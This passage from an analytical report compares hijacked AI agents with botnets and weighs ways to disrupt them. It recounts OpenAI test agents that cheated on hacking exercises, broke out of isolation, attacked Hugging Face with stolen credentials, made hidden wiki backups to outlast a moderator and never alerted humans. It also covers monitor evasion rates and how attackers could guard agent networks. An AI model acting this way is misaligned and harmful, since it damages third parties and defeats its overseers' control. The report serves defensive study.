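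Symantec caught a more ambitious attempt that summer. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the attackers sent their complete instructions to a decoy, expecting a real model to carry them out. In a mode they called "Skynet", the model was to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval, looking for vulnerable computers, breaking in, stealing passwords and installing cryptocurrency miners. The instructions came with about 74 tools, including one for controlling a botnet.

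The recruits in this case would mostly have been models, which answered requests from the attackers' program and had no legitimate task to be diverted from. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* nevertheless presents the case as an agent recruiting other agents into a botnet. If one model's owner closed the server, the attackers could presumably switch to another. The decoy carried out none of the instructions, so the case doesn't show how far a real model would have got with them. Symantec's report also gives no number of victims.

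### Cases without a server or a controller

In every case so far, a person decided what the agents or bots should do. Most cases also involved a command server, but ChatGPT ZombAI and the shared "constitution" used pages on GitHub instead, and Morris II ran without new orders.

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to working without an operator or a model provider. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm in the laboratory that uses a language model to plan a different attack for each computer it reaches. The worm runs a model that anybody can download on the computers it has already taken over, so no model provider can refuse its requests. Nobody has to direct it as it spreads. But the researchers chose its goal, and because it takes over computers rather than agents, it doesn't show that hijacked agents could organize themselves.

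In October 2026, Anthropic tested whether a model could copy AI software from machine to machine. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, a large model, reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had deliberately left the devices open. GLM-5.2 was too big to run on them, so it installed a much smaller model on each and kept running on a separate server. None of the other downloadable models in the test could complete the process without GLM-5.2's help.

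Anthropic's researchers said that a finished AI worm would have no central off switch, according to AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). In their experiment, however, switching off the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have stopped the copying. An outside computer scientist quoted by AFP cautioned that nobody had independently verified the work. He considered people who use AI to improve their hacking a bigger threat at present than AI systems acting on their own.

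The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test at OpenAI, and apparently nobody had hijacked them or told them to attack.

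## Whether AI agents can coordinate without a controller

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case so far of AI agents organizing a large project that nobody had asked for. It doesn't settle whether hijacked agents could do the same, because the agents in that attack had advantages that hijacked ones would probably lack.

In an ordinary botnet, the malware and its operator take care of coordination. Sality's bots came with a list of addresses, a message format and a key for checking orders, and a person chose the targets. Agents without a controller would have to do five things for themselves:

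1. find one another;
2. exchange messages that the others understand;
3. settle on aims and divide the work;
4. decide whom to trust;
5. recover when they lose members, messages or their meeting place.

A group that fails at the first two never forms. One that fails at the others may form and then achieve little.

### A hacking test and a web-research test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise names a flaw in a program, and the agent must use it to get a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises are impossible, because the named flaw doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

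*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents posted over 70,000 messages and files to a shared board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. There was far too much to read, so they had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, analyse most of it. The investigators caught it making errors and warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. They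 had no access to the other model, which was unreleased and accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted as they did.

The second incident began earlier but became known later. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Willison (2026) summarizes their timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents had web-research tasks with a time limit. OpenAI let them read the web but not post to it, but they found a way around this restriction and left about 18,000 messages on public wikis. Most were on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that had been almost inactive for years. Stanciuc (2026),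 in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki.

The four researchers had only public traces to work from and could not see the agents' reasoning. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that about half the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, and that much of the traffic came from Microsoft data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI at first declined to comment on findings it had not seen. Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the "wiki incident" in a post on X on 5 September.

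The messages carried 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. The agents chose the names themselves and one agent could have used several, so this isn't a reliable count of agents.

### Finding one another

The agents in the hacking test found one another by accident. They all downloaded software from the same internal store, which did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents with impossible tasks searched the store for ways to cheat and noticed that other agents were downloading from it too.

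One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, discovered that it could leave text in a shared store for other agents to see. It posted a request for help there on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 didn't know that other agents had started a different board in the same store about five hours earlier. Other agents had also used the store for messages in June, before OpenAI replaced it with an empty copy. Agents therefore came up with the idea of leaving messages there several times, but OpenAI had unintentionally made it easy by giving them all the same store.

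The agents in the web-research test could choose from the whole internet. *Немецкая википедия была лишь «верхушкой айсберга»* (2026), a Russian report on the case, says they tried several other wikis from 11 May and reached DseWiki on 24 May. They also kept trying other sites. Fortune (2026) reported 12 more websites within days of the first disclosure, and Slade Byrd told the magazine that the agents "tried a variety of venues". Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) says volunteers were still finding new sites in the second week of September.

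Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents ended up on one obscure site. Willison suggests that the model may have learned about it in training, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever improved its results. If agents scored higher after finding answers on DseWiki, later versions of the model might have started with some knowledge of where to look. The model would then be somewhat like an infected Sality file, which carries the addresses a new bot needs to join the network.

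It's also possible that similar models just search in similar ways. Willison notes that the agents looked for wikis running a particular type of old software. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* calls the wiki a focal point, a choice people make because they expect others to make it too. For example, two friends who lose each other in a museum may both go to the main entrance without agreeing to. Copies of one model should be especially good at this, since each can use its own choice to predict what the others will choose.

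Hijacked agents could use the same search habits if they ran on the same model, but they would lack any knowledge that came from OpenAI's training on this particular task.

### Exchanging messages

Messages on the hacking agents' board had to be short, and at first every agent posted to one long list. The agents soon began opening each message with "zz" and stating who should reply and where. They split files into hundreds or thousands of numbered pieces and wrote scripts to reassemble them. The investigators counted about 63,000 ordinary messages and 6,000 files. Nearly 25,000 messages were addressed to particular agents.

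Nobody announced these rules at the start, and new ones did not always catch on. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox for messages from other agents, but none left any. About five hours later, a different agent created its own mailbox because it found the main list too long, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. About eight hours after that, another agent noticed such a mailbox and copied the idea. By 13 July, the board held more than 19,000 mailbox messages.

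A more controlled experiment from the previous year also produced shared rules. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired up agents from groups of 24 to 200. Both agents in a pair picked a name from the same list and scored points if their choices matched. Agents remembered only their own recent rounds and weren't told they belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a common name, but a small number of agents that always picked a different name could switch the whole group to that name.

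The agents' task was much simpler in the experiment than on the board, because the researchers supplied the list of names and rewarded agents for agreeing. On the board, agents had to notice a useful habit among tens of thousands of messages and decide to copy it.

The wiki worked like a dead drop, letting agents help each other without running at the same time. At first they left links and data there. Agents had to answer up to five questions in a row, with little time for each, and many later agents received exactly the same questions as earlier ones. Once an agent had posted an answer, another agent with the same question could submit it almost immediately. The Russian report describes how agents began to treat earlier runs as scouts for later ones.

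Other agents have done this too. The law firm Steptoe cites an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which separate agents turned a public GitHub page into a "message board" for instructions and files that later agents used. Most of these agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the behaviour isn't specific to OpenAI's models.

### Settling on aims

OpenAI had given each agent on the hacking board the same kind of task, so the agents didn't have to negotiate a common aim. Hundreds of them had impossible exercises that they could pass only by cheating.

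The agents found a way to cheat within hours, when one suggested a method for calculating the flag for any exercise and another confirmed that it worked. The investigators believe that the agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the program.

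Sharing information helped them correct some other mistakes. When agents' working environments began to crash and restart, several agents blamed a lack of memory, but dropped the idea after others reported crashes without memory problems. They couldn't test their belief about the scoring program in the same way, because an agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer. A few set up scripts to report back to the board during scoring. One revealed part of the command that started the scoring program, but this wasn't enough to correct the mistake.

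The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on the company's site and asked the board whether anyone had login details. On 10 July another agent found working ones on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the attack and published the method on the board, after which hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part.

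Most of the agents did not need an order to join. The investigators had an analysis agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in information about the scoring program, while 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. The investigators did not have time to check these results carefully, but the gap is large.

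Agents could acquire an aim without a controller if one agent makes a discovery and others judge that it would help with what they are already trying to do. The project then grows as more agents join. This works only if the agents are trying to do similar things.

### Dividing the work

About ten hours after the main board started, a new agent arrived with the same exercise as PHASEONE10841. It had a much larger budget, so it could run for longer. PHASEONE10841 gave the newcomer its notes and let it take over the research.

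The newcomer began assigning work to other agents. It sent them hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those on the board while it was active, and some agents passed parts of theirs on to others. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from the newcomer, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

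It was therefore the most influential agent on the board for a time, but it did not control the group as an operator controls a botnet. It sent only about one in ten of the assignments, and nothing forced any agent to accept one. It also played only a minor part in the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents, including JAN183411 and LILY, coordinated the attack and assigned parts of it to the rest. JAN183411 became a coordinator after finding a way to run its own programs on Hugging Face's servers.

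The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment and files. An agent could be the "owner" of a file, call a HOLD to stop others changing it, or VETO somebody's plan. Once, a file that several agents needed disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what agents had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner thanked it when it returned.

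The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead because nobody had answered. Another found that somebody had overwritten its files despite a HOLD.

Some assignments were harmful to the agents that accepted them. One was to find out what would happen if an agent deliberately crashed the program it was supposed to break into, which would almost certainly make that agent fail its own exercise. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that were nearly out of budget or had little chance of passing, and sometimes pressed them to take part. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to postpone it for two hours. Another told it to keep its promise, and it apparently did.

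### Dissent

Agents could refuse to take part, but few did. One recognized the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of it. Another stopped short of deleting or restarting the company's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a restricted dataset, another vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it.

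These objections rarely changed what the group did. The investigators found many agents that recognized the attack was outside their task but carried on. One explained that the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

It's hard to say how much of this came from the agents' own judgement. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated messages on the board as legitimate instructions. The investigation did not cover the agents' training, but if this explanation is right, agents from a developer that trains its models differently might have been less cooperative.

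### Agreement without a board

Every agent on a shared board can read the original message, but an order in a peer-to-peer botnet may pass through many bots before it arrives. Relaying works well for signed orders because bots copy them exactly, but it would be less reliable for plans that agents have to interpret and discuss.

*AgentsNet* (2025), a benchmark by Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, tests how well agents coordinate when each can exchange messages only with its neighbours in a network. In one exercise, the agents have to choose exactly one leader, and in another they all have to agree on the same value. The best models did well in small networks, but their results got worse as the networks grew. The largest tests involved 100 agents.

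Coordination is difficult partly because messages may have to pass through many agents. In a chain of 100 agents, a message takes 99 steps to get from one end to the other, and one careless summary along the way can change it for every agent further along. Agents also have to know when they have finished, since two distant parts of the network may each have chosen a leader without knowing about the other's choice.

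The models of 2025 were weaker than those in the two incidents, so newer ones would probably do better. But the incidents don't show that large groups can agree in this way, because both groups had a place where every member could read everything, and the agents with the most impressive record of coordination did not form a peer-to-peer network.

### Deciding whom to trust

For more than four days, any of the hacking agents could post under any name, and they had no way to check who had written a message. On the morning of 13 July, one of them admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted action.

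The agents responded by signing important messages, as the operators of Gameover Zeus and Sality had signed their orders. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published the public keys needed to check their signatures, and the board held 429 signed messages.

But the bots in those networks received the operator's public key with the malware, so they could check from the start whether an order came from the operator. The agents started without a key that identified a sender they could trust. A signature could prove that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender was honest or even an agent. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

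Trust was a minor problem on this board because almost everyone had the same goal. The harm came from confusion over names, and the investigators describe no outsider trying to mislead the group. DseWiki was more exposed, since anyone on the internet could have changed an answer. But researchers didn't notice the agents' messages until late August, so the agents may have met few people who wanted to deceive them.

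Hijacked agents would face conditions closer to those on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the site listed more than 1.6 million agents, while researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in its database. Gal Nagli of Wiz could pose as any agent and rewrite any post until Moltbook fixed the flaws he had found. He pointed out that nobody could tell whether an agent or a person had written a post. Hijacked agents that met there could not have known whether their orders came from other agents, a rival criminal or the police.

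### Recovering after losses

The hacking agents handled the loss of individual members fairly well. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes before it ran out of budget. Others saved their notes on the board in case their environments restarted. When an agent disappeared after an experiment, the rest warned each other not to repeat the experiment.

The agents were less successful at surviving the loss of many members at once. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running, including every attack coordinator the investigators had identified. The investigators think some outside process ended them, but do not know which. The attack soon lost momentum. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, and some of them posted that their stolen credentials no longer worked.

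Losing the coordinators probably mattered, but the effect can't be separated from that of losing so many other agents. The attack had also failed to produce what the group wanted. For instance, the agent that had taken over from PHASEONE10841 had hoped to find a connection between Hugging Face and the exercises, and lost interest when its helpers found none.

The remaining agents went back to OpenAI's software store and gained administrator access to it. After 13 July, new agents found the old board and began signing messages as earlier agents had. The old messages were still there, so the new agents could learn from agents that had already stopped running.

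When OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, it erased the messages from June, but agents had a new board within two days of the tests restarting. These were new agents, and PHASEONE10841 had no knowledge of the earlier board. They had to work out their methods from scratch. A botnet recovers by restoring contact between its existing bots, whereas here a new group formed in the same place for the same reasons.

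A human moderator on DseWiki first noticed the agents' posts on 2 June and removed them. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits, and he spent days deleting pages by hand. On 19 June an agent noticed that he was working through them in alphabetical order. The agents then made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ", so that he would reach them last, and told others where to look if a page vanished.

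The moderator deleted about 100 pages a day on average, while the agents created almost 400. They also replaced the site's front page nine times. Activity stopped on 22 June. Thirteen internet addresses linked to OpenAI had visited the site the day before, and the researchers think OpenAI had found out and intervened. One more burst of edits, on a different subject, came on 1 and 2 July. Mynavi News reports that the moderator took about five weeks to repair the wiki.

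The backup pages protected the agents' messages but not the agents themselves, which all depended on the company that was running them.

### What hijacked agents would lack

The two incidents are strong evidence that a group of agents can coordinate without anyone giving it orders. In less than a week, the agents on the hacking board arranged their own communication, chose a target, divided up the attack and adapted when things went wrong. The investigators think the group achieved some results that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone. Agents on the wiki and in the British tests also formed groups, though simpler ones, so the hacking board was not an isolated case.

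But OpenAI had created nearly ideal conditions for coordination. It started tens of thousands of agents at about the same time, most of them running on the same model. They had similar tasks, the same software store and the same reason to cheat. Some had exactly the same exercise, so one agent's notes were immediately useful to another. No user was waiting for them to do other work.

Hijacked agents would be a more mixed group than the bots in a peer-to-peer botnet. One might manage a small company's invoices, another might write code and a third might book travel. They would run on different models, have different tools and start at different times. Each would also have its own user's task, and helping the others would often compete with it. An invoicing agent stuck on an invoice would have no obvious reason to look for an agent that books travel.

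An attacker could plant an instruction that gives hijacked agents a common aim and the address of a message board, and tells them to divide up the work. That would solve the hardest parts of coordination, but it would also make the attacker the group's controller. He would be much less involved than Sality's operator, because the agents could choose methods and respond to setbacks by themselves. On the present evidence, this is more plausible than hijacked agents finding each other and inventing their own purpose.

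The mixture of models may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because many agents with different owners run on the same few models. Spira and colleagues' study of coding agents found that models often guessed the same wrong address for a project. Hijacked agents might also choose the same meeting place without arranging it, though nobody has shown this.

A board would also make the agents depend heavily on one place, a weakness that peer-to-peer botnets were designed to avoid. Most of the hacking agents' messages were in one part of one store, and most of the wiki messages were on one site. Both groups tried other places, so losing a board might not have ended their cooperation. But agents that didn't have the current address would have had to search again, whereas a Sality bot that lost one peer could usually contact hundreds of others.

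| Task | Agents in the hacking test | Agents in the web-research test | Hijacked agents without a controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one another | Yes, through a software store they all had to use | Yes, after trying several sites; how they chose DseWiki is unknown | Doubtful, unless they share a model or the planted text names a place |
| Exchanging messages | Yes, with formats they developed themselves | Yes, mostly answers and data for later agents | Likely, once they have a common board |
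| Settling on aims and dividing work | Yes, but from similar tasks and with a shared mistake about scoring | Partly; they shared answers to the same questions | Least certain, since their owners' tasks differ |
| Deciding whom to trust | Weakly; signatures came late and few agents used them | Hardly tested; anyone could edit the messages | Difficult among strangers, some of whom may be impostors |
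| Recovering after losses | Partly; notes survived, but the attack faded after many agents stopped | Yes against deletions, until activity stopped on 22 June | Possible while a board or copies survive; untested otherwise |

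## Which disruption methods would work on hijacked agents

Each botnet takedown worked because the bots depended on something that defenders could reach, such as a server, a peer list or a person. Hijacked agents depend on some of the same things, and most also depend on a company's language model. There is no known takedown of a network of hijacked agents, so any comparison has to be based on how agents work and on a few tests and incidents.

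The comparison leaves out agents that merely installed ordinary malware, since defenders can treat those computers like any other bots.

| Method | What it relied on in botnets | What defenders could use against agents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing servers | Bots fetched orders from machines that police could reach | Most agents need a model provider's servers at every step | Models on private machines |
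| Poisoning | Bots accepted addresses from strangers | Agents read strangers' messages, which usually have no signature | Agents may ignore or check a message, and rivals can write too |
| Blocking meeting places | Registries could redirect the bots' domains | A shared board's owner can close or edit it | Agents can look for another board |
| Arrest | The operator was the only source of new orders | Police can arrest whoever writes the instructions | Useless if the agents set their own aims |
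| Cleanup | Bots ran an uninstaller, or owners removed the malware | Owners can delete planted text and replace passwords | Copies survive in emails, documents and other agents |

### Cutting agents off from their model

Unlike a Sality bot, which keeps running when it loses its operator, most agents stop as soon as they lose access to their model, because they need it to decide what to do next.

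Edwards (2026), in *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI hold a kill switch for the personal assistant OpenClaw because most users had connected it to one of their models. The model receives the agent's instructions and its requests to use tools, so the provider can check them for signs of hijacking. Edwards suggests looking for requests that recur at fixed times, heavy use of tools that contact outside addresses, and interactions with cryptocurrency wallets. The provider could then cancel the agent's key, a long password that gives it access to the model.

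This would be much quicker than the Emotet operation, in which police seized servers in eight countries. It would also reach agents behind home routers, because those agents open the connection to the provider themselves.

An uncompromised OpenClaw agent shows many of the same signs as a hijacked one. For example, its routine jobs also recur at fixed times. Edwards counts 770,000 agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of them are hijacked. A test that catches 90 per cent of the hijacked agents and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would flag 6,930 hijacked agents and 15,246 uncompromised ones. If providers cut off every flagged agent, more than two-thirds of those cut off would not have been hijacked. Edwards points out that the owners of these uncompromised agents would include some of the providers' most enthusiastic paying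 customers.

A provider could be more selective if it had a copy of the planted text. An agent has to send its stored instructions to the model to follow them, so the provider could search incoming requests for that text and refuse only the requests that contain it. The rest of the account would keep working. However, an attacker can easily reword the instructions, and agents may also reword them as they pass them on.

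Tests of Anthropic's monitoring system suggest how much a provider could miss. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company ran the system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks evaded the system in all ten runs, and it caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed these attacks to test whether the system could spot sabotage, so they are only a rough guide to how well it would detect hijacked assistants.

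### Other providers and private models

An agent that loses access to one provider can switch to another if it has a key, and many users store keys for several providers. The coding service OpenCode, for example, held its users' keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Providers would have to act together, as defenders did against the several channels of Gameover Zeus.

Model providers can do nothing about a model that runs on the user's own computer, because they can't watch its requests or cancel its keys. Edwards wrote in February 2026 that hobbyists might be able to run a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 at home within a year or two. The laboratory worm that Guan and colleagues built already ran its own model on the computers it took over.

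Even when agents run on private models, the owner can switch off the computer or a hosting company can close a rented server, but defenders first have to find each machine. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed advanced AI chips that would stop working without valid authorization. According to Axios, the plan would need cooperation between countries with access to such chips, and engineers would have to make the existing technology harder to bypass. The plan would presumably do little about chips that people already own.

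### Government orders to providers

Governments can also cut off a model through its provider. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports, though the purpose was not to stop hijacked agents.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced that July, would go further. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. The fine for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful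 AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a powerful model.

The bill would probably not help against a thousand hijacked email assistants that steal invoices, because the theft, though a crime, would not be a catastrophe. Shutting down a model would also affect everyone who uses it. Lieu, the Democratic congressman who sponsored the bill, says the government should restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. Even a partial restriction would affect other users unless the provider could apply it to the hijacked agents alone.

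### Switches for owners

A company can stop its own agents without waiting for the provider. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account. It also blocks the passwords and keys the agent needs. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a similar product sold by CrowdStrike, which ends the agent's program, prevents a restart and cuts off network access.

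Blocking an agent's access to its tools matters more than telling it to stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that a separate program, called a harness, connects the model to its tools. As long as the harness accepts the model's requests, the agent can ignore an instruction to stop and keep working. The article recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organization tells its agents to stop and checks that they can no longer reach anything. The drill should test the agents as a team, since they may behave differently together.

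An owner also has to know that something is wrong. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the difficulty is "knowing which one to stop, in time". OpenAI now partly addresses this for its own agents by requiring staff to pause any activity that sets off its monitoring system, unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But it made that judgement in hindsight, about agents it was running itself, and a family with a hijacked assistant has no security team to alert.

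### Misleading agents on a shared board

Defenders could poison the peer lists of Gameover Zeus and Sality, but they couldn't give the bots new orders without the operator's signature. Agents on a shared board usually have no such signature check. A message in plain language can contain an address, an order or both, and the agent reading it can't be sure who wrote it.

Besides separating the agents from one another, defenders who join the board could therefore announce a false meeting place, report that a job is already finished, or tell all the agents to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that each agent's output becomes another agent's input, so a single malicious message could spread through the whole network. A defender's message might spread the same way.

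A rival criminal could use the same opening as the defenders to redirect the agents to himself, perhaps after the defenders believed they had dealt with the problem. Researchers who examined Moltbook's first 72 hours found 506 prompt injections, which according to Edwards made up 2.6 per cent of the posts in the sample.

An attacker could protect his network by including his public key in the planted text and telling agents to obey only messages with a matching signature. Defenders would then face much the same barrier as in Sality, but a less dependable one, because Sality's code checks every signature, while an agent may forget or misjudge the check, as at least one apparently did in the OpenAI incident.

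Defenders can't rely on hijacked agents to obey them either. Rehberger's agents sometimes followed only part of his instructions, and they might do the same with a defender's. Embrace The Red notes that many owners use a cheaper, weaker model for their agents' routine checks, which makes hijacking easier. A defender's message might also be most likely to work during those checks, although nobody seems to have tested this.

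False messages can also cause harm. A bot given a false address fails to connect, but an agent that reads "the project is cancelled" might delete its owner's files or write to the owner's customers. Honest agents read the board too, and some might act on the message.

### Closing or taking over the board

A shared board that gives hijacked agents their orders has the same weakness as an old botnet's command server. If the planted text names only one page, the page's owner can cut off the agents' orders by deleting that page. Gameover Zeus took more work to disrupt, because registries had to redirect 1,000 domains a week.

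However, the agents may move to another board. OpenAI's web-research agents tried several sites and made backup copies when a moderator deleted their pages. Hijacked agents could do the same if their instructions included searching for a new place, or if they had saved a list of alternatives. Closing a board would then separate the agents that found the new one from those that didn't, and defenders would have to search again.

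Keeping the board open may be more useful. Its owner could remove the orders and record which machines still come to read them, much as defenders do with a sinkhole. Edwards reports that hundreds of thousands of agents checked the posts on Moltbook every four hours, so this could give the site's owner a lot of influence. The site would also record the internet address of an agent that browses from its user's computer. If an agent uses a browsing tool on the provider's servers, the site would record only the provider's address, and the provider would have to identify the customer.

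A board without an owner would be harder to disrupt. On 30 January 2026, a project called MoltBunker appeared on GitHub and promised to copy agents' instruction files across a peer-to-peer network in return for cryptocurrency. Edwards thinks it was most likely an attempt to make money from OpenClaw users, but he considers the design partly feasible if somebody pays for it. If such a network were built, deleting one copy would achieve little, and defenders would have to go back to blocking the model or misleading the agents.

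### Arresting the person behind the instructions

The value of an arrest depends on how the attacker gives his orders. If he posts each new task himself, the arrest stops the tasks. If the agents follow a page that he can edit, as Ash followed its "constitution" on GitHub, police with control of his account and the necessary legal authority could replace the page with an instruction to delete the link from memory. This would resemble Emotet's uninstaller, except that the agents might not follow the instruction correctly. If the planted text contains everything the agents need, as in Morris II, an arrest does not affect agents that already have it.

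An arrest is useless if no person directs the network, but investigators shouldn't be too quick to assume that no one does. According to Fortune (2026), people controlled the agents on Moltbook, averaging 88 agents each, even though the site presented itself as a community of autonomous agents.

How to respond to a cyberattack can depend on who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises by the research organization RAND in which current and former officials and analysts played members of the US National Security Council. They faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, without knowing who was responsible. Participants favoured an assertive response if the attacker was China, but wanted China's help if the attacker was a rogue AI agent, and they could not do both. They therefore looked for steps that made sense in either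 case, such as isolating data centres that the attack might have reached.

Defenders could use the same approach with hijacked agents. Blocking stolen keys and deleting planted text would help whether or not the network had a controller, so defenders could do both before a criminal investigation ends.

### Removing planted text and stolen keys

Agents are easier to clean than computers in one respect, because hijacking doesn't change the model itself. An owner who deletes every planted instruction has an ordinary agent again, but finding them all is hard. Embrace The Red lists memories, databases, scheduled tasks and the files that describe an agent's identity or "soul" as places where instructions can survive. They can also survive in add-on skills.

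Edwards quotes a warning from Palo Alto Networks that an attacker can plant harmless-looking fragments in an agent's memory over time, which the agent later assembles into instructions. A search for known malicious text would miss each fragment.

Suppose an email hijacks a woman's AI assistant, and she deletes a strange instruction she finds in its memory. When she later asks the assistant to search her old emails, it reads the same message and is hijacked again. To prevent this, she would also have to delete the email and any summary of it that the assistant had saved or sent to another agent. Rehberger warns that even an agent confined to a restricted environment can pass on an attack in a summary to the main agent.

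The assistant may also have copied her passwords and keys. Cleaning the agent doesn't stop somebody else from using a stolen key. Lebanon24 (2026) summarizes an article by an expert at BeyondTrust, a security company, who says the account's owner has to cancel the key with the company that issued it and may not know it was stolen. The article is about a leak at OpenCode that October. The service said 1.4 per cent of its users were affected, and some users reported unauthorized charges of up to $1,700 in one night.

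Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* describes a similar cleanup in a guide that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026. After an incident, an organization should disable every password and key the agent could have used, rebuild the affected systems from verified copies, and look for anything the agent left behind to regain access. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the organization should check its monitoring and shutdown controls before restarting any agents. The guide is mainly for companies that train and test powerful agents, but the steps would suit hijacked agents too.

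An owner who rebuilds an assistant from an old copy loses whatever it has learned since. If the copy dates from after the hijacking, the planted text may come back with it. Rehberger recommends monitoring configuration and skill files for unexpected changes, which could also help an owner find a clean copy. Asking the agent to inspect itself is less reliable. One of Rehberger's agents noticed the planted text, but a hijacked agent might have instructions to hide it.

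Providers could help more with some agents than with others. ChatGPT's memories are on OpenAI's servers, so the company could delete a planted memory. OpenClaw's files are on the user's computer, so a provider could block the planted text each time OpenClaw sent it to the model but couldn't delete it from the file. The text could work again if the user switched to another provider.

### Who could send a stop message

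In 1988, Robert Morris released a worm that infected about a tenth of the 60,000 computers on the internet within a day. He tried to send instructions for removing it, but Edwards recounts that the network was too clogged to deliver them. A stop message might reach hijacked agents without difficulty, but someone would have to decide who had the right to send it.

The owner of an agent can tell it to stop. A provider can probably refuse to serve it under their contract, and the owner of a board can decide what appears there. Outsiders are in a weaker position. A researcher who writes an instruction for a stranger's agent is using prompt injection, as the attacker did, and this is unlawful in some places even when the researcher means well.

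Police might ask a court for permission to send hijacked agents a stop message, as the FBI sought permission to remove PlugX. The FBI had tested a fixed command and could tell the judge what it would do. Investigators could test a stop message on the most common models, but each agent has different tools, memories and tasks and might interpret the message differently, so the judge would have to approve a text whose effects nobody could fully predict. Agents also belong to people in many countries, so permission from one court would cover only some of them.

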